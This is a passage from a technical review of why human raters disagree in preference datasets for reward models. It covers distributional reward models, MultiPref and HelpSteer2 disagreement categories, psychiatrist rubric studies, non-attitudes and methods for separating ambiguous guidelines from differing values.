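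Repeated judgments can't reveal non-attitudes, because a rater who has no preference and guesses looks the same as one who is unsure. An option to abstain does reveal them. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a rule that chooses whether to average out the disagreement, personalize the answer or ask more questions. With 512 anonymous votes per pair, the rule did about as well as chance. When it also had up to 64 repeated judgments and 64 judgments with an abstain option, it chose correctly with high reliability. The data came from the researchers' own model, so the result confirms the mathematics and shows roughly how many labels the rule needs, but not how real raters behave when they can abstain.

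Grading answers one at a time is another way to fix the widths. Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances of a yes, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$\sigma=\frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=t_1+\sigma z_1.$$

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, an answer that 84% of raters place above the low threshold and 16% place above the high one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. An answer for which those shares are 55% and 45% also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is about 8. The first answer is average according to 68% of raters, and the second according to only 10%.

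Fang and colleagues tested this on four datasets that record how raters split. Without the extra labels, the mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. For example, after training on MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, it picked the better answer in 73.2% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. Its means and standard deviations were also strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information beyond the means. With the extra labels, accuracy rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%, and the correlation weakened.

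However, the researchers made these labels by taking one quality score per answer from another reward model or a language model and cutting it at two points. The labels can fix the scale, but they don't record disagreement among raters. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the stronger model's judgment of quality. A developer who wants the widths to measure human disagreement would need several people to grade each answer.

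### Later distributional models

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the categorical approach and reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% above earlier reward models. Using labels of good, normal and bad to tie the scores to absolute quality changed average accuracy across four benchmarks by less than one percentage point in either direction.

Its loss counts a tie between two scores as a failure to predict the choice, whereas DPL's loss counts it as half a success. Suppose all raters are indifferent between two answers and split evenly. DPL can give both answers the same single score and predict 50%. Under the other loss, that tie would always count as a failure, so the model has to spread out the scores of at least one answer. Indifference then produces the same wide distributions as disagreement.

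*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Its model generates scores by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, as image generators do, so the distribution of scores can take any shape. Wang, He and colleagues trained it on numerical ratings of up to 19 qualities and compared its output with a dataset in which several raters had scored each answer from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the model's distributions were closer to the human ones than those of a baseline that gave every answer the same dataset-wide distribution. For correctness, the baseline was closer on two of three measures.

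The model's distributions had several peaks for 37.6% of the answers on which the raters' helpfulness scores differed by at most one point, and for 55.5% of those on which they differed by two or more. The second group makes up about 43% of the dataset, so an answer with several peaks has about a 53% chance of belonging to it. The peaks are therefore some evidence of human disagreement, but they would not detect it reliably by themselves. Because the model learned from ratings, its success does not show that comparisons would have been enough.

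The benefit of penalizing wide distributions was also small on ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean when choosing the best of several answers, and accuracy rose by between 0.06 and 0.38 percentage points. Letting the model skip the 30% of cases it was least certain about helped more, raising its accuracy on the rest of one benchmark by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

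Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the original mean-and-variance loss on two datasets with several raters per pair in *Diverging Preferences*. Given one pair on which raters strongly diverged and one on which they did not, the widths and means from models trained with this loss identified the divisive pair about 55% of the time on one dataset and 57% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. These models predicted raters' choices correctly only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for Bradley–Terry models. Distributional models that Zhang and colleagues trained on every rater's graded judgments identified the divisive pair 58% to 65% of the time.

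## What raters in preference datasets disagree about

A wide distribution of scores suggests that raters disagree about an answer, but it doesn't show why. Finding the reasons requires each rater's vote on each pair of answers, and public datasets used to include either one vote per pair or only the merged votes. Zhang and colleagues released the separate votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and read samples of the disputed pairs. They concluded that most of the disagreement comes from differences between individuals rather than from mistakes.

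### How often raters disagree

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters, from a pool of 189 recruited through the online platform Prolific, judged each pair, marking one answer as slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters, from a pool of roughly 1,000 in the United States, judged each pair, scoring each answer separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point lead as a slight preference and a larger lead as a significant one.

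They called a pair diverging if the raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. For example, if one HelpSteer2 rater gives the two answers 5 and 3 and another gives them 3 and 4, the pair is diverging. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Raters less often had significant preferences in opposite directions, which happened on 15% of the 500 MultiPref test pairs and 12% of the 576 HelpSteer2 test pairs.

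A raw rate of disagreement does not allow for the agreement that would arise by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa does:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one rater gives the rating $i$ and another gives $j$ to the same item, and $E_{ij}$ is how often we would expect this if they rated independently. The squared distance makes a conflict between strong opposite preferences count far more than one between a slight preference and a tie. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

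Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. If two raters chose between A and B without ties and each picked A half the time, these values would mean that they agreed on 63% and 69% of pairs, compared with 50% if they guessed.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the dataset's own documentation, reports very different figures for agreement. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after improvements to the process and 0.791 in the final release. These figures cover scores for single answers, which can agree closely when preferences do not. If one rater gives two answers 4 and 5 and another gives them 5 and 4, the raters are only a point apart on each answer, but they prefer different answers.

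The improvements also removed disagreement from the data. Wang and colleagues clarified how the guideline applied to difficult cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions. They also kept only the three most similar judgments out of as many as five, and their contractor dropped raters who often disagreed with others. They then deleted the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. The released dataset excludes about half of the judgments. The clearer guideline may have resolved some misunderstandings, but discarding dissenters raises kappa whatever the reason for their dissent, so we can't tell from the increase how much the guideline contributed.

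### Ten categories of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 diverging pairs at random from each dataset and used them to develop ten categories of reasons for disagreement. A pair can belong to several categories, so the shares in the table add up to about 160% for each dataset.

| Category | Example of a disputed pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
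| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
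| Refusal on safety grounds | One answer lists ways to discipline a pet physically and the other rejects the idea | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | One answer interprets a garbled sum and the other declares it impossible to evaluate | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
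| Errors | Two wrong algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Cohen's kappa, which here counted only identical sets of categories as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Agreement was moderate, so a different team might well have produced somewhat different shares. The samples were also small, and a share of 38% estimated from 100 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points.

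The share of disagreements in the refusal categories depends heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which were likely to produce refusals, whereas more than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The datasets are easier to compare using shares of all pairs, including those on which raters agreed. On that basis, length contributes to disagreement in about 15% of MultiPref pairs and 11% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and errors contribute in between 5% and 6% of pairs in both datasets.

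Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and the reading of an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements. A dispute over an unclear prompt could disappear if the user explained what they wanted, but two people who like different poems may never agree. Two raters can also disagree about a flawed response without either making a mistake, because they can notice the same flaw and differ on how much it matters.

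### Reward models on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models on each dataset, one version on a single merged label per pair and the other on every rater's label. All started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The table shows the Bradley–Terry models' average confidence in the answer they scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, merged labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, merged labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
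|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences in both directions | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The MultiPref model trained on merged labels was as confident about diverging pairs as about pairs the raters agreed on. This is unsurprising, since merging gives a three-to-one vote the same label as a unanimous one. Training on all the votes lowered the model's confidence by about the same amount for both kinds of pair.

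Individual votes help less than one might expect because the model has to infer from the text alone whether raters would split on a new test pair. An ordinary reward model can signal a split only by giving both answers similar scores, but raters often split over plainly different answers, such as a long one and a short one. If the model has learned that raters favour length on average, it will confidently prefer the long answer. This would also explain why the MultiPref models were most confident where raters held significant preferences in both directions.

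The same problem affects language models that act as raters. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a standard judging prompt, and it named a winner for 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which human raters diverged and 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57% and 65%, so there the judge was somewhat more willing to call a disputed pair a tie. When human raters diverged on a pair in which one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Labels from such a judge would therefore favour one side of a dispute while appearing consistent.

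### Models that flag disputes

The distributional models that did better at this task learned from both which answer raters preferred and how strongly they preferred it. One version keeps DPL's mean and standard deviation for each answer and uses the distribution of the difference between two scores. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for the first answer, and anything larger as a significant preference. Differences below −0.5 count as preferences for the second answer, with the same limits. Training matches the predicted shares of these five responses to the raters' actual responses.

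Suppose the mean difference is 1 in favour of A. If its standard deviation is 1, about 31% of raters should significantly prefer A and under 1% should significantly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, the shares are 43% and 20%. Several graded votes on one pair therefore give information about how widely opinions vary, which a single forced choice does not. The second version, for HelpSteer2, predicts the share of raters who would give an answer each of the five possible scores. It treats an answer as divisive if both the lowest and the highest score are likely.

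Zhang and colleagues measured how well reward models detect disputed pairs using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair above a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of a dispute, which gave an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional models reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

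The researchers describe this as an improvement of 0.16. Measured from 0.5, the gain is about 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.15 on HelpSteer2. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, the better detectors still misidentify which is disputed more than a third of the time. They are useful for choosing pairs to send to more raters but too weak to replace those raters. The mean-and-variance version predicted raters' choices about as well as the Bradley–Terry models, with 66% accuracy on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2.

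### Taste, mistakes and gaps in the guideline

The researchers based their claim that most disagreement reflects individual taste on their own reading of the answer pairs. They did not ask the raters to explain their choices. Reading two answers can show that one is longer, but not that a rater preferred it for its length.

Careless votes can't be identified from the text of the answers. If a rater clicks the wrong button on a pair whose answers differ in length, the dispute looks like one about verbosity. Suppose all four raters prefer A, but each picks B by mistake 10% of the time. About 34% of such pairs would then receive at least one vote for each answer, not far from MultiPref's 39%. But mistakes are unlikely to explain all the disagreement. In the simple two-way case above, a 10% error rate would still leave kappa at 0.64, and lowering it to 0.268 would require each rater to pick the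 worse answer about a quarter of the time. Carelessness could therefore account for many of the disputed pairs without being the main reason for low agreement.

The categories also lack a comparison group, because Zhang and colleagues classified only diverging pairs. Answers from two different models usually differ in length, whether or not raters agree about them. To show that length causes disagreement, one would have to find larger or more common length differences in diverging pairs than in pairs raters agree on.

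The guideline may also explain disagreements about length. The one Wang and colleagues published for HelpSteer2 rates length on a separate scale, from succinct to verbose. Its top helpfulness score goes to an answer "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", and the helpfulness scale has no rule on whether longer answers are more or less helpful. One worked example scores the single word "No" as more helpful than a full sentence with the same meaning, but it concerns a yes-or-no question. For the necklace question, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean thorough and one who takes it to mean direct could both be following the guideline. Their disagreement could come from differing tastes or from the lack of a rule on how length affects helpfulness.

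In HelpSteer2, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness scores was only 0.06. Length may have hardly mattered to raters, or some may have favoured long answers and others short ones, so that the effects cancelled out. The 44% share for verbosity makes the second explanation more plausible. Even if it is right, it doesn't show whether the two groups had different tastes or interpreted the guideline differently.

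Researchers who do ask their raters why they disagree sometimes find that the instructions were unclear. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, three raters evaluated each of 1,908 items under detailed written definitions. Through follow-up interviews and analysis, the researchers traced disagreement on 696 items, more than a third, mainly to ambiguous definitions. They removed those items and ran a second round with a clearer guideline. The task was narrower than judging general chatbot answers, so the proportion may not carry over, but the study shows that even detailed instructions can cause disagreement.

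Some pairs may also be hard to judge under any guideline. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that trained raters repeatedly encountered pairs that were too ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context to judge with confidence. A rater who has to choose anyway may record a choice without having a preference, a possibility that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises for preference data in general. The researchers' reading makes it likely that taste plays a large part in these datasets, but cannot establish the proportion.

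### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

One response to these doubts is to use experts, train them together and interview them afterwards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) did this for answers to people with mental-health problems. The researchers wrote prompts that varied in clinical severity and in how directly the user described the symptoms. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts, giving 360 answers. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together aligning their use of the rubric. Each then scored every answer on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

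Their main statistic was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. The eight qualities ranged from 0.087, for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, to 0.295, for active listening. The pooled value was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and other error. Averaging the three scores raised the range to 0.223–0.556.

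The psychiatrists disagreed more on some topics than others. Their scores differed from the three-person mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 points for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Disagreement also depended on which model wrote the answers. On boundaries, the average difference was 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4. Agreement measured on an older model's answers may therefore not apply to a newer model's.

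Much of the disagreement followed a pattern. On boundaries, the psychiatrist the study calls Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 96% of the answers that Rater A gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.203, so the psychiatrists differed more than they would have if someone had shuffled their scores at random. A constant gap between raters is enough to produce a negative alpha.

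A gap like this matters less for a reward model trained on comparisons. If C gives both answers in a pair a 2, C has no preference on that quality, and subtracting one of each rater's scores from the other removes the gap between C and A. The low correlations therefore don't measure how much the same psychiatrists would agree on pairs. They matter directly when a developer averages the scores or trains a safety classifier on them.

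Comparisons have a different weakness, since a single choice does not show which quality decided it. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers on separate scales. Surface features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own scores for accuracy and harmlessness. The study does not examine disagreement between raters, but it shows that even a clinician's choice between two answers may not be a judgment about safety.

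Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists for 45 to 60 minutes each and found three outlooks. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Rater B asked whether the answer would encourage the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Rater C stressed cultural context. C gave high marks for boundaries only when an answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies, that more training could reconcile them only by producing conformity, and that an average of their scores does not represent anyone's judgment.

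The interviews make this the stronger evidence that the raters' values differ, but the study has only three raters, all trained in the United States. Each psychiatrist scored every answer once, so we can't tell from these data how often they would have repeated the same score.

Jafari and colleagues' interpretation of C's harm scores also conflicts with the published rubric. C gave the highest scores on both harm scales, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, which they take to mean that C saw the most potential harm. That would fit C's strictness elsewhere, but on the rubric a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm". If the psychiatrists used the scale as published, C saw the least harm. If C reversed the scale, the scores reflect a misunderstanding that the training session did not correct.

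The rubric's wording on boundaries could also have produced the split between A and C. It describes a 2 as an answer that lacks a disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that clearly states the model's role and recommends professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a doctor, avoids diagnosis and never mentions that it comes from an AI meets half of each description. C's explanation fits a 2 for the missing disclaimer, and A's fits a 4 for the referral. They may hold different views on what an AI must disclose, as the interviews suggest, but they also had to decide for themselves which half of the description counted.

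## Telling ambiguous guidelines from differing values

One round of scores can't show whether the psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries because of the rubric's wording or their values. To tell the two apart, a developer has to change something, such as the wording of an item or the guideline, and see whether the raters' judgments change.

### Four causes of the same label

Suppose a guideline asks raters to mark a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. A user makes a bigoted remark, the chatbot politely changes the subject, and four raters mark the answer unsafe. Ana thought she had to judge the whole conversation, and the user's remark was offensive. Ben judged only the answer, but the guideline forbids answers that endorse prejudice, and he thought letting the remark pass endorsed it. Carla knew the guideline allows a change of subject, but she believes a chatbot should object to bigotry.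 Dev had no view but had to choose a label.

Ana misunderstood the task, which is a task error. Ben's label comes from guideline ambiguity and Carla's from value diversity. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes these three causes. Dev's label is a non-attitude, an idea from survey research that *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) applies to preference data. In 1964, the public opinion researcher Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Other survey researchers found that the pattern of answers changes sharply when people are allowed to say they don't know.

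Each cause should leave a different trace.

| Cause | The rater sees the same item again | Where disagreement occurs | The developer clarifies the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task error through carelessness | The label often changes | Scattered across items | Little changes |
| Task error through misunderstanding | The label stays the same | Items with a feature that raters should have ignored | Disagreement disappears |
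| Guideline ambiguity | The label stays the same | Items on which the wording has two readings | Disagreement shrinks |
| Value diversity | The label stays the same | Items on contested subjects | Raters may follow the new rule but still want something else |
| Non-attitude | The label often changes | Items on which few people have a view | Little changes, but raters abstain if they can |

One rater can show several of these patterns, since a person with firm views on bigotry may have none on the tone of a recipe. It makes sense to start by showing raters the same items again, because this takes little extra work and reveals which judgments are too unstable to need a deeper explanation.

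### Repeating and rewording items

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. For five raters who judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. If a rater gives a repeated item the same label 80% of the time, 20 repeats estimate that rate with a standard error of about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a rater who is guessing, but not to rank careful raters.

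A developer can also reword an item without changing its meaning. If the judgment changes, it depended on the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a judgment a constructed preference, meaning one that a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out.

The researchers searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, where people from many countries scored chatbots' answers in their own conversations, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 raters scored how harmful various requests were from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

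Neither figure measures unstable judgment alone. For PRISM, the researchers' robustness check used the same similarity threshold but counted 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM participants usually scored several chatbots' answers to the same opening message, so the larger set probably contains many pairs with the same prompt and different answers. Someone who scores a good answer above a poor one is not being inconsistent. Even in the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

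The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of animal abuse. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The researchers count these cases as consistent in their finer classification.

The other three pairs provide a better estimate, because the researchers judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent. In these pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. However, only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between the two reactor requests, which received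 average scores of 80 and 65.

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues read these cases and sorted them into four groups.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to a greeting |
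| Constructed preference | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Failure of measurement | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the user's words |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for an answer that agreed with a political statement |

These people scored inconsistently, but the researchers had to infer why. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, because they could not imagine a preference that would explain the scores. Moving a slider carelessly could produce the same scores, and a careless rater has no particular reason to use the "unsure" option that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. The 44 cases also can't show how often people change their scores, because the researchers chose those cases for their inconsistency.

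### Consistent raters and strict raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent raters change the outcome. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores, drawn at random}}.$$

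A rater with a ratio well below 1 gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, which the researchers treat as a sign of stable preferences. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores that were on average 13.2 points higher than those of the other half. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they count 17 reversals when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% apparently combines the two counts. If so, keeping only the more consistent raters reversed about 11% of verdicts. Some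 of these reversals may be due to chance, because drawing panels from a random half of the raters would also reverse some verdicts on prompts near the threshold.

Dividing by each rater's own expected variance corrects for strict raters who give nearly everything 100, who could otherwise look consistent because they have little variance in any theme. Suppose there are 20 prompts in four themes of five, and a rater gives 100 to all but one, which gets 0. The ratio is 4 in the theme with the exception and 0 in the other three, so it averages 1, the value that random grouping would give.

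The correction fails when strictness follows the themes. Suppose that three of the four themes are sensitive and the last one is harmless.

| Rater | Sensitive themes | Harmless theme | Average score | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 100 for every prompt | 0 for every prompt | 75 | 0 |
| Discriminating | 100 for two requests for dangerous instructions, 0 for three requests for safety information | 0 for every prompt | 30 | 1.02 |

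Both raters might give every prompt the same score if they saw it again, yet by this ratio the blanket rater counts as perfectly consistent and the discriminating rater as no better than random. If strict raters tend to condemn whole themes and lenient ones tend to distinguish between requests, the negative correlation could arise even if every rater's judgments were stable. Removing raters with high ratios would then remove a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure improves a reward model.

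Actual repeats avoid this problem, but they can't detect a steady misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Ana would likewise mark any conversation with an offensive user as unsafe every time she saw it, and Ben would do the same whenever the chatbot changed the subject. The steady judgments that remain after the developer removes the unstable ones may reflect misunderstanding, ambiguity or values.

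### Modelling each rater's rules

The next step is to find out what the steady raters respond to. Oesterling and colleagues infer each rater's rules from the labels. Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision.

They first use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list the safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and answers. Merging near-duplicates leaves 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An embedding model then marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. The concepts record only what is in the text, so two raters' rules should differ only if the raters treat the same content differently.

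Finally, the researchers fit a simple model to each rater's labels. It treats every text as safe unless certain concepts appear. One version adds up weights for the concepts, and the other learns rules such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". Because concepts can only push a label towards "unsafe", the model can't learn odd rules such as "safe because it mentions food".

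Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five language models acting as raters. On new texts from two datasets, the fitted models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of these raters' labels. In another test, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models recovered the difference. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind a fitted model's prediction. In most cases, the fitted model and the language model it imitated gave the edited text the same label, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

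These tests show that the method can recover a large, simple difference between raters. They are weaker evidence that it works for individual people. A person who has labelled a few hundred conversations may have given only a handful of labels relevant to any one rule, so some rules will fit by chance.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Each of 123 raters judged every conversation, giving 43,050 labels, and safety experts supplied a reference label for each conversation. The researchers added concepts that describe behaviour, such as "the model asks a follow-up question". They then compared the rules fitted to each rater with those fitted to the experts' labels and looked for rules that only the rater had.

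They found three patterns among the raters who marked an answer unsafe when the experts had marked it safe.

- Some raters marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had said, even when the chatbot's answer was harmless. The researchers call this a misunderstanding of the task.
- Others objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark instead of refusing or correcting it. The researchers attribute this to the guideline, which did not settle whether deflection was good enough.
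- A further group objected to follow-up questions on harmful topics, which can invite the user to continue. The guideline did not clearly cover this case either.

The rules identify the feature raters reacted to, but the researchers supplied the reason. A rater who marks friendly answers to hateful users as unsafe may have misunderstood the task or may believe that a friendly tone is itself a failure. A developer could check by pairing the same hateful remark with an answer that firmly rejects it. Ana would still mark the conversation unsafe, but Ben and Carla would not. This test can't distinguish Ben from Carla, because both object to deflection.

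Oesterling and colleagues looked for value diversity by fitting rules to the majority label within each demographic group and examining the rules that one group had and another lacked. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most Millennial raters marked this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters with a college education objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which raters with a high-school education or less considered safe.

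The researchers checked whether a group's unique rules explain its unique labels. Of the conversations that group A marked unsafe and group B marked safe, they counted the share that only A's unique rules caught. The rules often caught a sizable share, but this doesn't rule out chance. Two random halves of the same raters would also disagree on some of the 350 conversations, and the method would find rules to fit those disagreements. The rule behind the tea example combines misinformation with a chatbot that refuses to comply, and it doesn't describe advice to drink tea well. Comparing the demographic groups with random groups of the same size would show how much of the difference goes beyond chance.

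A real difference between groups could also come from the wording. Two generations may understand "harmful" differently and still want the same behaviour from a chatbot. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which raters disagree and about what, but not why.

### Checking the written principles

When raters split over deflection, a developer can check whether the guideline determines which answer is better, using a method from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). For a pair of answers and a principle $c$, let $s_c$ be 1 if the principle favours the first answer, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. Every pair then falls into one of three cases.

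| Case | Condition | What disagreement between raters suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one $s_c$ is not 0, and all those that are not 0 have the same sign | Task error, or raters who reject the principles |
| Conflict | Some $s_c$ is 1 and another is −1 | A guideline that does not rank its principles, or raters who rank them differently |
| Indifference | Every $s_c$ is 0 | A gap in the guideline, differing tastes or non-attitudes |

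Buyl and colleagues define the cases, and the last column follows from their definitions. They illustrate conflict with a medical question that has two answers, one advising the person to take an aspirin and the other to see a doctor. The aspirin answer does better on helpfulness, and the doctor answer does better on referring people to experts.

They applied the scheme to two datasets, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered public views on how a chatbot should behave, and had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs of answers. On the rest, they either agreed on an answer or favoured neither.

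Where the principles agreed on an answer, human raters still chose the other one on 28.9% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the evidence for that is limited. The raters did not work from these 21 principles, and Anthropic largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. A consensus can also rest on a single principle that slightly favours one answer while the other 20 favour neither.

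GPT-4o's reading of the principles also affects the result. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against its own consensus less than 1% of the time. Two other capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, did so on 9.3% and 15.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, so some of the human departures probably also reflect reasonable differences over what the principles favour. A developer testing its own guideline should use the principles that the raters actually received and have several people judge what each one implies.

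For pairs on which principles conflict, Buyl and colleagues count how often the raters' choices agree with each principle. They then rank the principles by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these counts. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked near the top, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom.

These priorities describe the raters as a group. Like a reward model's scores, they can't show whether every rater wavers or different raters hold firm, opposite views. A developer who has recorded which rater made each choice can fit the priorities separately for each person. If two raters have stable, opposite priorities, either the guideline didn't specify the order or at least one of them didn't follow it.

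A more detailed guideline may still leave gaps. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but tends to create more conflict, while making principles more specific reduces conflict but often increases indifference. A guideline that said only "do not give medical advice" would settle the aspirin question but not cover a request for help with a diet.

### Clarifying the guideline and relabelling

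The most direct way to test whether a guideline is ambiguous is to clarify it and collect labels again. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a three-phase protocol that they used for seven labelling tasks.

1. All ten raters label about 50 items from each task, so that unclear rules come to light.
2. The researchers collect the raters' questions, give everyone the same answers and revise the guideline.
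3. Five of the ten raters independently label each of the 1,500 items in the task, without seeing one another's labels.

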